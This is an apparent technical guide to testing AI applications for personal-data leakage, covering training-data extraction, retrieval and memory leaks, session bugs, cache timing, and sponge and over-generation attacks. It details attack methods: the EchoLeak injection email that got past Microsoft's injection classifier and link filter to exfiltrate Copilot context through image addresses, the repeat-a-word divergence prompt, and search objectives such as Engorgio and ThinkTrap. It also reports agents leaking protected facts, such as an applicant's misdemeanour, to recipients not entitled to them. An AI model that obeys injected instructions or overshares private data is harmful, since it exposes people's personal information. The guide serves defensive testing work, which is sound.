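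These membership tests are still weak for personal data. Luo and colleagues tried eight of them on text containing email addresses and measured the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a test ranks a random training record above a random outside one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and nearly all their results were between 0.50 and 0.60. They also subtracted any score below 0.5 from 1, so guessing would have averaged slightly more than 0.5. A test's failure to flag a record is therefore very weak evidence that the record was absent from the training data.

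### From GPT-2 to production models

*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) traces this research to 2021, when Carlini and colleagues recovered personal data word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It sometimes stopped repeating the word and produced training text instead, a behaviour they called divergence.

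A provider can block requests to repeat a word forever without removing any memorised data from the model's weights, so refusing such a request does not count as passing a memorisation test.

Nazare and colleagues cite later work that extracted training data from closed production models, including GPT-4, using only the models' replies. They also cite a study in which GPT-4o named the title and author of 69% of book passages that researchers had translated into languages in which the books had never appeared. So production models retain training text, but a published book probably occurs in training data far more often than most people's phone numbers. The most precise figures for personal data come from smaller open models, because researchers can search their training data.

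### How to run the test

The tester starts with records known to be in the training or fine-tuning data, called members, and chooses similar records known not to be, called non-members. If the members are mostly business customers with addresses like first.last@company.com and the non-members have Gmail addresses, the model may guess one group's addresses more easily than the other's, even if it has memorised neither. The best way to avoid this is to set aside some records at random before fine-tuning and use them as the non-members. The tester should also check that the addresses in these records don't occur elsewhere in the training data, such as in another customer's complaint.

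A company that does its own fine-tuning can plant canaries too. In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026), Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues created 100 fictitious patients and gave each a medicine with an invented name. They divided the records into five groups and put 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 copies of each record into the training data, depending on the group. This lets a tester see how repetition affects leakage without risking a real patient's privacy. Some invented names may be easier to guess than others, so they compared each group's results with those of the model before fine-tuning.

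The tester then prompts the model about members and non-members with graded amounts of context. The lowest level is only a format, such as a blank email header. Higher levels add the person's name, then part of the original record, and finally all the text that came before the address. The low levels show what a stranger could get, while the highest approximates the worst case. The tester should turn off document search, memory and web access, or the address may come from the context instead of the weights.

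The tester counts an address or number in the model's output only if it matches an entry in a list of true values, ignoring differences in capitals or phone-number punctuation. Each value counts once, however often it appears. An address that the tester typed into the prompt doesn't count.

### Why an address-shaped string proves nothing

Models can generate made-up email addresses, just as they can generate made-up system prompts. When Makhlouf and colleagues gave GPT-Neo-1.3B 5,000 prompts that led up to an email address or phone number, it produced an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses. Only 27 matched addresses in the Enron training data, so counting all the strings as leaks would have given a figure about 60 times as high.

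The most striking result came from GPT-J-6B, the largest model tested. Given 5,000 email headers with every field blank, and allowed to write up to 256 tokens after each, it produced an average of 4,963 strings in the form of email addresses over three runs, of which 374 (7.5%) were real Enron addresses. The 95% margin of error was 75 either way.

The first twelve words of real training emails produced 413 addresses. The blank header produced almost as many, probably because it looked like the start of the emails in the training data. Ordinary sentences leading up to an address produced only 114. Real training text had a larger advantage for phone numbers, producing 180 compared with 76 for the blank header.

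These counts may be too low, because Makhlouf and colleagues checked only for Enron data and the models had also trained on a lot of other text. But they may also include lucky guesses, since a model that writes a common name and adds "@enron.com" will sometimes produce a real employee's address without having memorised it. The study had no addresses from outside the training data with which to measure how often this happens.

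Makhlouf and colleagues count these guesses as leaks because a real person's contact details appear either way. That is reasonable for measuring exposure, but removing an address from the training data won't stop the model from guessing it.

### How much of the leakage comes from cues?

Luo and colleagues measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt. They removed spaces and punctuation, found the longest run of characters that the prompt and the answer shared, and divided its length by the length of the answer:

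cue = length of longest shared run / length of answer

For email addresses, they calculated the cue separately for the parts before and after the @ sign, left out endings such as ".com", and averaged the two results, weighted by length. Suppose the prompt is "The email of Maria Lopez is" and the answer is maria.lopez@gmail.com. The prompt contains all ten letters of "marialopez" and, because "email" contains "mail", four of the five letters of "gmail". The model has to supply only the "g", so the cue is (10 + 4) / 15, or about 0.93.

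Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models on records in 32 languages. Given up to 100 tokens of the text that preceded each address in training, the largest model reproduced 527 email addresses, or 1.08%. The average cue score was 0.90 for those addresses and 0.50 for the ones it missed. When they counted only records with a cue score below 0.5, the success rate fell to almost zero in every language. Prompts that gave only a person's name or a few other details recovered 0.06% of email addresses, and about 80% of these were Gmail addresses, typically built from the person's name.

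They then repeated the test on 16,826 records that weren't in the training data. At each cue level, the models did about as well on these as on the training records. This is the study's strongest evidence, because the models can't have memorised records they weren't trained on.

The low-cue test alone would be less convincing. Many addresses contain their owner's name, so excluding high cues also excludes addresses that the model could have guessed but may have memorised.

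Cues in the prompt can't explain the GPT-J result, since a blank header contains no names. The model might have written a name and then built an address from it. But guessing alone should have produced rare addresses about as often as common ones, unless the common ones were much easier to guess. The rise from 0.2% to 27% with repetition suggests that the model had memorised many of the addresses. The two studies used different kinds of data, and the Enron emails repeat some addresses many times. Neither study's rate should be applied directly to another model.

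### Members against non-members

Wang and Asokan made the most direct comparison. They fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on 10,000 Enron emails. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts with a partly blank passage and fills the gaps in any order instead of writing from left to right. They then showed the model 50 tokens of each 100-token passage and checked whether it restored the email addresses and phone numbers in the hidden part. They repeated the test on Enron emails they had left out of the fine-tuning.

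| Part of the passage shown | Emails, members | Emails, non-members | Phones, members | Phones, non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.95% | 0.12% | 1.75% | 0.05% |
| End | 2.20% | 0.00% | 1.43% | 0.09% |
| Both ends | 6.33% | 0.11% | 4.56% | 0.05% |
| Middle | 2.71% | 0.05% | 4.56% | 0.16% |

The non-member rates are low, so guessing can explain only a small part of the leakage. Before fine-tuning, the model recovered at most 0.03% of the member email addresses in these four tests, which also suggests that fine-tuning caused the leakage.

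Wang and Asokan then gave the model text with only the personal data hidden, as in a redacted document. The fine-tuned model restored 40.5% of the email addresses exactly, compared with 1.4% before fine-tuning. A company that publishes redacted records and also offers a model trained on the originals could therefore expose much of the data it redacted.

Ordinary left-to-right models can be just as vulnerable. Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on the same kind of data, recovered 35.9% of email addresses from the preceding text alone. When the researchers generated 16 candidates and chose the one that best fitted the text after the address, the rate rose by 14 percentage points. The rates are high partly because training made five passes over the data, so a company that makes only one may see less leakage.

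### Extraction in other languages

Nazare and colleagues took English web passages that led up to an email address, phone number or Twitter handle. They translated the passages into French, Italian, Spanish and German and prompted the models with both versions. GPT-J-6B, a mainly English model, produced 726 correct email addresses from the English prompts but only 121 from the French ones. Qwen2.5 7B, a multilingual model, produced 328 from the English and 227 from the Spanish. Translated prompts recovered phone numbers less well than email addresses, reaching at most 29% of the English count.

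The researchers searched the web for a sample of 200 translations of each data type and found no exact copies, so the models had probably not seen the translations in training. But they can't confirm that Llama or Qwen saw the English originals. They also had no comparison group of text known to be absent from the training data. Because a translation keeps the names and usernames that help a model guess, some of the apparent transfer may come from these cues.

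Rewording the English prompts cut the number of correct email addresses and handles to between a quarter and a third of the original, so exact wording seems to matter more than language, at least for multilingual models.

Testing in other languages matters most after a fix. Nazare and colleagues cite research in which a fact deleted from a model in English usually survived in Spanish or Chinese, so the retest should include every language the application supports.

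### A worked example

Suppose a shop has fine-tuned a model on old support tickets. A tester gives the model the start of 1,000 of these tickets, each from a different customer, and collects one reply to each. The replies contain 300 different strings that look like email addresses, of which 40 match the right customer's address. The tester then repeats the test with 1,000 comparable tickets that the shop held back from training and gets 4 matches.

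The verified rate is 4.0% (40 of 1,000) for members and 0.4% (4 of 1,000) for non-members. The difference is 3.6 percentage points, or about 36 more addresses than we would expect from guessing. With groups this large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The tester may report the following:

> Given the start of a ticket, the model completed the customer's email address for 40 of 1,000 tickets in the training data and 4 of 1,000 matched tickets outside it.

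The tester may add that this is good evidence of memorisation, but shouldn't report that the model leaked 300 addresses, that 30% of replies contained personal data, or that the model memorised exactly 36 addresses. The figure of 36 is an estimate, and the tester can't tell which four or so addresses were guesses. The other 260 strings are unverified, and a few may belong to real people whose details came from somewhere else.

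The report should give the size of the control group. If the 4 matches had come from only 100 held-back tickets, both rates would be 4%, and the test would give no evidence of memorisation. The report should also state how much of each ticket the prompt contained, because an attacker who has none of that text may get far fewer addresses.

### Testing without the training data

Many companies use a model trained by a provider that won't disclose the training data. They can't choose records known to be in that data, so they can't measure memorisation properly. If they fine-tuned the model themselves, they can run the full test on their fine-tuning data and use the original model as a further comparison.

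A company can test whether its application reveals personal data by asking volunteers for permission to look for their contact details, prompting the assistant with their names, and checking the answers with them. Invented names are a useful control, because if the assistant offers an address for a person who doesn't exist, its answers about real people deserve little trust until someone has checked them.

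A correct answer shows that the application disclosed a real person's details, but not whether the model memorised them or worked them out from the name, so the report should not state a cause. If no details appear, the company has learned only that these prompts failed for these people.

The company can also test the model on public web pages that were probably in its training data and compare the results with those for similar pages published after training ended. Nazare and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama and Qwen, but without a control group. The comparison is still only suggestive, because the older pages may not have been in the training data, and a newer page may repeat details from an older one.

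### What reduces memorisation

Deduplication removes repeated text before training. The Enron results suggest that it should help a lot, since addresses that occurred 14 or more times made up 20% of the total but 83% of those recovered. But if a customer's address appears in 60 different tickets, removing duplicate documents won't help, and the model would still be trained on that address 60 times. Zhao and colleagues also cite evidence that approximate copies can cause memorisation. Even perfect deduplication would leave some risk, because Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 3 addresses that occurred only once.

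Scrubbing replaces names, addresses and other identifiers with placeholders. Zhao and colleagues scrubbed their patient records with a filter made by OpenAI, where several of them work, and then measured the probability that the fine-tuned models assigned to each invented medicine. Scrubbing protected the medicines little more than ordinary fine-tuning did, because the filter didn't classify them as private. The result shows that a scrubbed record can still contain facts that a patient would want kept secret, but it isn't a fair test of how well the filter protects names, which it was designed to remove.

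Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the model. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps each example's influence on every training step and adds random noise. Its formal guarantee is that, for any set S of possible trained models and any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one example,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here M is the training process, and smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. In Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, ε was 8 and δ was 0.00001. Since e^8 is about 2,981, this fairly weak guarantee allows one example to make an outcome almost 3,000 times as likely. It also covers only one example at a time, so it is weaker still for a patient with 64 records.

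In practice, DP-SGD did much better than this guarantee requires. The models showed little sign of having memorised the medicines, even medicines with 64 copies. But they also learned less about medical records in general than most of the other fine-tuned models did.

Zhao and colleagues found a better compromise by telling a language model to rewrite the records, replacing any rare detail that might identify a patient with a plausible fictional one. This protected the medicines better than ordinary paraphrasing and produced more capable models. However, the method has no formal privacy guarantee and requires an extra model call for every record. All these results come from one run per method on synthetic records, so small differences between methods may not replicate elsewhere.

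Further training does not reliably remove memorised data. After Wang and Asokan trained their Enron model to follow instructions, it recovered fewer email addresses but about as many phone numbers as before, or slightly more, in three of four tests.

An output filter leaves the memorised data in the weights, and one that looks only for exact matches misses near matches, as it does with system prompts. In Wang and Asokan's redaction test, the model restored 28.9% of phone numbers exactly, but 41.3% with at most two wrong tokens. Someone who can try a few variations might work out the correct number from a near match. Blocking everything that looks like an address catches more, but it also blocks the shop's own contact details and the many addresses the model has invented.

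## Testing for personal data leaking from context, memory and other users' sessions

Most of the personal data that an assistant handles never enters the model's weights. A shop's assistant gets a customer's address from an order database or a stored conversation, moments before it writes the reply. Testing is therefore easier than for memorised data, because the tester can plant a fictitious record in one place and look for it in another. The data can reach the wrong person by four routes:

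- Document search returns text that the user has no right to read.
- The assistant's memory or tools pass data to the wrong recipient.
- A software fault puts one user's data into another user's session.
- A shared cache responds faster to text that somebody else has already sent, so a stranger can work out what they sent.

### Deciding what counts as a leak

Many scanners search the output for strings that look like phone numbers or card numbers. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity suggests a better criterion. As *Loose Lips* (2026) summarises it, sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the social context the information came from. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes each flow of information by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning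 the terms for passing the information on.

Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant that she is recovering from surgery and asks for the courier to carry her parcel upstairs. The assistant can properly pass this on to the courier. If it also includes her explanation in a warranty claim sent to the manufacturer, that is a leak, even though the sender, the information and the person it describes are the same. A scanner that looks for identifiers would miss "recovering from surgery" and might flag the shop's own phone number.

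Panebianco and colleagues point out that a fixed filter can't block every sensitive detail because nobody can list them all in advance. Some leaks also reveal a sensitive detail without stating it. In one of Staab and colleagues' trials, an agenda mentioned "SIV procedure deviations" and remedial action, which was enough for a manager to infer that he or she was under a confidential audit.

People also disagree about privacy norms, so before running the test, the tester should write down who may receive each planted fact. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to decide afterwards that an awkward result was acceptable.

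### Accounts, canaries and where to look

A shop might need four test accounts:

| Account | May read | Planted record |
|---|---|---|
| Customer A | Her own orders | An order with a note about surgery |
| Customer B | His own orders | An order for a surprise party |
| Support worker | All orders and complaints | An internal note on a complaint |
| Manager | The above and staff files | A warning to an employee |

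Each record contains its own canary string, and an invented fact in case a paraphrase drops the string. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Ask for each record from an account that may read it. If the assistant can't find it, a later failure to leak it means nothing.
2. Ask from every account that may not read it, first directly and then through ordinary questions on the same subject.
3. Search for the string and the fact in everything the application produced.
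4. Trace each match back to the component that first passed the data on.

The third step has to cover much more than the replies. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) lists seven places to inspect: final answers, messages between agents, data sent to tools, data returned by tools, shared memory, logs, and saved files. The addresses of links and images in the answer also need checking.

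El Yagoubi and colleagues measured three of the places where data can leak in systems where one agent coordinates others. Across 4,979 runs with models of the GPT-4o generation, private data appeared in 27.2% of final answers, 46.7% of shared memories and 68.8% of messages between agents. At least one of the three contained it in 68.9% of runs. Checking only final answers would therefore miss violations in 41.7% of all runs, which is about 61% of the runs that had a violation. The paper incorrectly gives the 41.7% as the share of violations missed.

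These figures come from a strict rule that an agent should receive only the private data its task requires. Giving a scheduling agent a diagnosis breaks the rule, even if no unauthorised person sees it. A tester should report this as a weakness, and as a leak only if someone not entitled to the data can read the message, memory or log that contains it.

### Retrieval that ignores access rights

Document search usually converts the question and the documents into lists of numbers and returns the documents closest in meaning to the question. This measure of closeness doesn't account for permissions, so the search can return documents the user isn't allowed to read. *ControlNet* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital doctor who asks about the hospital's revenue and gets financial records meant for other staff. The application is at fault for putting the records into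 the model's input, because the model can't reliably check who may read them.

The tester should inspect the passages the search returned as well as the reply. If customer B's question retrieves the note about customer A's surgery, the access control has failed, even if the model doesn't mention the note in that reply. The tester should word each question several ways, since a small change can bring a different document to the top of the results. Repeating the questions after withdrawing the support worker's access and deleting a record can also show whether the search index has kept old permissions or old text.

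Membership inference works on document stores as well as on training data, so a retrieval system can reveal that it holds a record without printing it. Makhlouf and colleagues tested a method that sends part of a record as a question and measures how closely the reply resembles the record. If the record is in the store, the system will probably retrieve it and give a closer reply. The method also measures the model's uncertainty about the words it generates, which should be lower when the record is in its context. A classifier trained on records known to be inside or outside the store then uses both measures to predict whether this record is in it.

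Makhlouf and colleagues found that the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was unreliable for judging whether a record is in the store, because a classifier with little evidence tends to label records as present. In their tests, 60% to 90% of the candidate records were in the store. Labelling every record as present would score 0.75 at 60% and 0.95 at 90% without detecting anything. A tester should therefore report how often the method wrongly labels absent records as present. The tester should also compare the reply with only the withheld part of the record, because a reply that repeats the question would otherwise look like a match.

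Panebianco and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers extracted text from retrieved documents. They warn that such studies used the Enron emails, which many models have also seen in training, so some of the leaked text may have come from the weights. Testing with a newly invented canary avoids this problem because the model can't have seen it in training.

### Memory and tools that reach the wrong recipient

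An agent can also leak data that it was allowed to read. In one *AgentCIScope* test (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a recruiting coordinator asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to email an engineering manager about the current job applicants. The agent read the recruiters' notes and included one applicant's old misdemeanour, which the manager wasn't entitled to know about. Nobody had attacked the agent or asked for the criminal record. The model wrongly included the record, and the application let it send the email without a check, so both need attention.

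Guo and colleagues built 936 such tasks across 11 applications, including email, calendars and chat. Each task has a list of protected facts, and the agent doesn't see this list. A language model had to reject the disclosure of each fact from three points of view, ranging from very protective of privacy to fairly relaxed. Another check compared the disclosure with a privacy law.

The tests covered 12 combinations of model and agent software. In a single run, the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's development kit. The rate also depended on the software, as Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw. Running each task five times increased the share with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points, so a single run without a leak is weak evidence that a system won't leak on that task.

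These rates would be far too high as estimates for everyday work, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked something. They also worded the instructions to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing or exact quotations. The comparison between agents is more useful, although choosing tasks this way may put models that make the same mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage.

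On average, agents leaked 84.7% of protected personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but only 17.1% of credit-card details. Some of the preferences may not have deserved protection. In a check of 50 tasks, a human reviewer agreed with 94.3% of the protected labels, but thought a guest might reasonably want hotel staff to know some preferences. Contextual integrity has this difficulty in general, because somebody has to decide what the norm is.

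PrivacyBench, a test set by Staab and colleagues, measures leaks over a longer period. It has 986 sequences of four to eight tasks, with new emails, notes and calendar entries arriving between tasks. Each sensitive fact has a list of people who may know it. Without special protection, six models avoided leaks in 68.1% to 89.5% of individual tasks, but in only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences.

The drop is about what we would expect if the results were independent. If each task has an 89.5% chance of passing, six in a row will all pass 0.895⁶ ≈ 51% of the time, and the best model's rate was 52.9%. An assistant that looks fairly safe in single tests can therefore be quite likely to leak something in a week of use. Between 86% and 92% of leaks occurred in tasks that the agent completed well enough to meet the target. Gemini models both generated the test data and judged the results, so the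 exact figures need some caution.

To test memory, the tester can tell the shop's assistant about the surgery in one conversation and, in another, ask it to email the manufacturer about a faulty kettle. The request should sound ordinary and ask for a complete account of the fault. The tester looks for any mention of the surgery in the email, both before and after it is sent, and in any data passed to other tools. The tester then deletes the memory and repeats the request, since a summary of it may remain elsewhere.

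### EchoLeak

With EchoLeak, an attacker could use an email to take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails, files and chats. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), researchers at Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished its patch in May, and the researchers published their findings in June.

Ravia (2025) gives a first-hand account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The attacker sent an employee a long email that covered many ordinary office subjects and repeated hidden instructions under each. This made Copilot likely to retrieve part of the email when the employee later asked about one of those subjects. Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions, but it let these instructions through because they seemed to address the human reader and never mentioned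 AI.

The instructions told Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and put it into the address of an image. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but it missed links written in a less common format. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee didn't have to click anything. The browser would contact only approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and this service sent the data to the attacker's server.

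Although the attack is called "zero-click", the employee still had to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email. The question could be innocent, and Ravia says his team knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including earlier messages and retrieved files. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and *EchoLeak* (2025), a later case study, also reports no known use by real attackers.

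The attack used indirect prompt injection and would have leaked whatever the context held. The model followed instructions in a stranger's email, but most of the fault lies with the application, which combined that email with private data and gave the model a way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the attack an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products.

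A tester can check for the same weakness by planting a canary in a test employee's mailbox and sending the employee an outside email with instructions to put the canary in a link or image that points to a server the tester controls. The tester then checks the server's logs, because the canary may arrive there even if nothing looks wrong in the chat window. As with any suspected injection, the tester should then repeat the test without the instructions.

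### One user's data in another user's session

In the best-known leak between sessions, on 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other users' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that connected OpenAI's servers to a cache of user information, so the leak required no attacker and did not involve the model.

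The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache. Each request and its answer used the same connection, which the library then reused for somebody else. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed on the connection, and the next request there could receive it. Usually the data was of the wrong type and caused an error, but sometimes the type matched and the server accepted another user's data as valid.

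At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI made a change that accidentally caused many more cancellations. Over the next nine hours, the bug may have exposed the payment information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active then. Depending on where it appeared, this could include a name, email address, payment address, and a card's type, expiry date and last four digits. Some confirmation emails also went to the wrong people. OpenAI believed that other people had actually seen the data of extremely few users, because they would have had to open one of those emails or a particular account page during those nine hours. It took ChatGPT offline and later contacted the affected users.

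The fault was in the infrastructure, and a tester who asked one question at a time would almost certainly have missed it. A better test is to run many sessions at once from accounts with different canaries, cancel some requests halfway, and check every page and email for another account's canary. The tester should also investigate unexplained errors, since this bug produced errors more often than leaks, and should switch accounts in the same browser and restart the service in case an old session survives.

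### Timing differences in shared caches

A serving program can save the work it did while reading the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins with the same tokens, so the second reply starts sooner. If customers share this cache, one customer can guess the beginning of another's message, send it, and see whether the reply starts unusually quickly. Guessing one unknown name in a standard form is much more realistic than guessing a long personal letter. The leak comes from the serving infrastructure, since the text of the reply reveals nothing about the other customer's message.

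To test whether accounts share a prompt cache, the tester sends a long text beginning with a canary from account A. The tester then sends the same text from account B and, for comparison, an equally long one that nobody has sent. The tester measures the time to the first token of each reply and repeats the comparison many times, varying which text account B sends first. Each trial needs new strings, because account B's own request may have cached the text. If the provider reports how many input tokens came from the cache, that figure is better evidence than the timing.

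Other users' traffic can also change response times. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, found that the delay between output tokens rose with the total graphics memory that requests on a server were using. An outsider could use these delays to estimate how busy the server was, but not to learn what anyone wrote, so a slow reply alone doesn't show that personal data has leaked.

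### What the defences fail to stop

The best defence against the wrong document reaching the model is to check permissions before retrieval, so that the application searches only documents the user may read. Yao and colleagues instead propose a firewall that detects suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. It separated risky queries from harmless ones with an area under the ROC curve above 0.909. The firewall may be useful as a second layer, but unlike an ordinary permission check, it relies on estimating which queries are risky.

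Even a perfect permission check wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was allowed to read the data that Copilot retrieved. It also wouldn't have kept the applicant's misdemeanour out of the manager's email, because the coordinator's agent was allowed to read the notes.

Session isolation gives each user separate memory and cache entries. Giving each customer a separate prompt cache removes the timing leak between customers, but some computation has to be repeated. Isolation can still fail in an underlying shared component, as it did in ChatGPT's connection pool. OpenAI therefore added a second check that cached data belongs to the user requesting it. Neither measure stops an assistant from sending a customer's own data to the wrong company.

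Redaction removes or masks personal details before they reach the model or the recipient. It works best on details with a recognisable form, such as card numbers, which are also among the details that Guo and colleagues' agents leaked least. It does little for details without such a form, such as preferences or a remark about surgery. It also can't be used to withhold details that the assistant needs for its task, such as the address for a delivery.

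Outbound filtering checks replies, links and tool arguments before they leave the application. Panebianco and colleagues' filter learns from past conversations that a person has labelled safe or harmful. On their test of personal-data leaks, it scored 0.97 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.84 for Llama Guard, a general safety filter. Such a filter can still miss a harmless-looking phrase that means more to the recipient. Staab and colleagues give the example of "medical hardship" in a message to a hospital that can look up the patient's records. The EchoLeak attack got past both a link filter and a list of approved addresses.

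Telling the agent to protect privacy had little effect. In Staab and colleagues' tests on three models, it changed the share of tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash it made the result worse. Their defence, PrivacyFlow, makes the agent plan what each recipient will learn before it acts. It cut the number of tasks with leaks by 53% to 80%, but the agents did their tasks less well. Gemini 3.8 Flash also took about 3.9 times as long with it.

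PrivacyFlow can ask the user when it is unsure. When approved requests were counted as safe, the share of GPT-5.4 sequences that passed on both privacy and usefulness rose from 69.9% to 98.2%. But the agent asked for approval in 89.4% of tasks, and another language model played the user and accepted most proposals. A real person asked this often might soon stop reading the requests.

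## Testing for sponge inputs

A sponge input only makes a model call use more computing resources and doesn't leak information, so a tester can look for sponge inputs one call at a time. Testers need a separate test for agents that call the model in a loop and for the quotas and bills of a whole service.

### The original sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues observed that two inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of work from the same neural network, and gave two reasons. First, the amount of computation depends on the input. A translation model runs once for each token it writes, so text that splits into many tokens or leads to a long translation takes more work. Second, inputs produce different levels of sparsity, the share of zeros among the numbers passed between layers. Many networks turn every negative number into zero, and some chips save energy by skipping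 multiplications by zero. On those chips, an input that produces fewer zeros uses more energy.

They used a genetic algorithm to find text inputs that exploited the first effect. They began with a pool of random strings, measured how much energy or time each one took to process, and kept the tenth that took the most. They then joined the left part of one remaining string to the right part of another, made random changes, and repeated the process. An attacker who can only time a service's responses can use the same method.

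The best sponge examples increased processing time by only about 30% in two tasks where the model reads a sentence and outputs a label, but they increased it 21-fold in a third reading task. In three of the four translation models, time rose by a factor of 23 to 26 and energy by a factor of 26 to 31. (The paper's text gives 30 as the highest factor for time and 26 for energy, but its table reverses them.) Sponge examples developed on one translation model were much less effective on others, raising time and energy by a factor of 1.6 to 3.3, compared with 26 to 43 on the original model.

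The 6,000-fold slowdown of Microsoft's Azure translator should be interpreted more cautiously. The 50-character inputs did create extra work, since their translations were thousands of characters long. But the factor compares a six-second response with an ordinary response time of one millisecond, which is remarkably fast for a translation. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that Azure cached translations of repeated inputs. If it had also cached translations of the ordinary sentences, the factor is partly due to caching. Azure reported confidence above 0.9 in its translations of the sponge inputs, so an alarm for low confidence would have missed them.

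### Why attackers now aim for long output

Sparsity matters less for today's chatbots. Gu and colleagues point out that ordinary programs for graphics processors generally don't skip zeros, so an input that removes them has little effect. The attack still works on hardware designed to exploit sparsity. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) attacked spiking networks, which do almost no work when their artificial neurons aren't firing. They increased the number of operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, and the network still gave the same answer for at least 98% of inputs. For image models, *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that take a fraction of the computing time Shumailov and colleagues needed.

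In a chatbot, the number of times the model runs varies far more than the computation each run requires, so an attacker gains most by delaying the end-of-sequence token.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, argue that the older attacks don't work on modern language models. Those attacks relied partly on typing errors, which current models tolerate, and on a component called cross-attention, which most current models lack. But in their own tests, sponge examples had no effect on three of the seven assistant models and raised Alpaca's average output length from 179 tokens to 834. It's still worth including a few meaningless strings in a test, because they take almost no effort to make.

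### Delaying the end-of-sequence token

Dong and colleagues' attack, Engorgio, requires full access to the model's internals. It searches for a 32-token prompt by minimising the probability of the end-of-sequence token at every position in the text:

L = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_S

Pᵢ is the probability that the model would end its output after the first i tokens, and S is the maximum length. The search can't adjust real tokens gradually, so it works with weighted blends of tokens and converts them into a prompt at the end. A second term favours text to which the model assigns high probability. Without it, the real output might soon differ from the one the search optimised.

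The tests covered 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. For Samantha, an assistant model, the average combined length of prompt and output rose from 314 tokens to 3,952, a factor of about 12.6. For LLaMA-2-7B it rose from 819 to 1,024, a factor of 1.25. Every LLaMA-2-7B run reached the 1,024-token limit, so the smaller increase reflects that limit rather than greater resistance.

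Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens, from 0.1 to 0.7 cut the share of StableLM runs that reached the limit from 98% to 33%. At 0.7, the model often gave a brief reply that it hadn't understood. Adding a plain request for a long answer before the Engorgio prompt raised the share at 0.7 to 83%.

Later attacks need only the model's replies. Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, built two of them. EOGen breeds prompts of three to seven English words and gives each a score:

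R = L − 2ℓ − 5(B − i)

L is the length of the output, ℓ the length of the prompt, B the output cap, and i the position at which the model stopped. The last term applies only if the model stopped. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, a five-word prompt whose output ends after 1,000 tokens scores about −76,000, while one whose output runs to the cap scores about +16,000. The search therefore strongly favours prompts that keep the model from stopping.

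Another attack, RL-GOAL, trains a small network to write up to 64 tokens of text that makes the target model keep generating for as long as possible. Training requires many long model calls, but the attacker can then reuse the network on other models.

Neither Engorgio nor these attacks test whether the answer stays correct. Their prompts mostly don't contain a question, so there is no correct answer to compare with. (The request to repeat a word forever, which made ChatGPT reveal training text, is a cruder way of getting long output.)

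### Making a model reason for too long

An attacker can lengthen a model's reasoning trace by giving it a hard problem. The OverThink attack uses a decoy problem. For example, if a customer asks whether a kettle is in stock and the page the assistant retrieves also contains a logic puzzle, the assistant may work through the puzzle before correctly answering that the kettle is in stock. Gu and colleagues note that a monitor that checks only answer quality may miss such an attack.

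*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompts that contain no recognisable problem but still make a model write at length. The attack uses only the length of each reply. It represents a 20-token prompt as a list of 20 numbers, converts the list into text, sends the text to the model, and adjusts the numbers towards those that gave the longest output. Searching over 20 numbers takes far fewer model calls than trying every possible combination of tokens.

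The tests ran the attack on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and capped each output at 4,096 tokens. The attack reached the cap on four models after a search that used 10,000 output tokens, and on the other four within 100,000. At mid-2025 prices, the search cost about 10 cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

ThinkTrap's budget of 10,000 tokens covers only two outputs of 4,096 tokens, which gives the search little feedback and raises doubt about how much it contributes. Perhaps these reasoning models write thousands of tokens in response to almost any strange prompt. Two other search methods did worse on Gemini with a small budget, so ThinkTrap probably adds something, but a comparison with random 20-token prompts would show how much.

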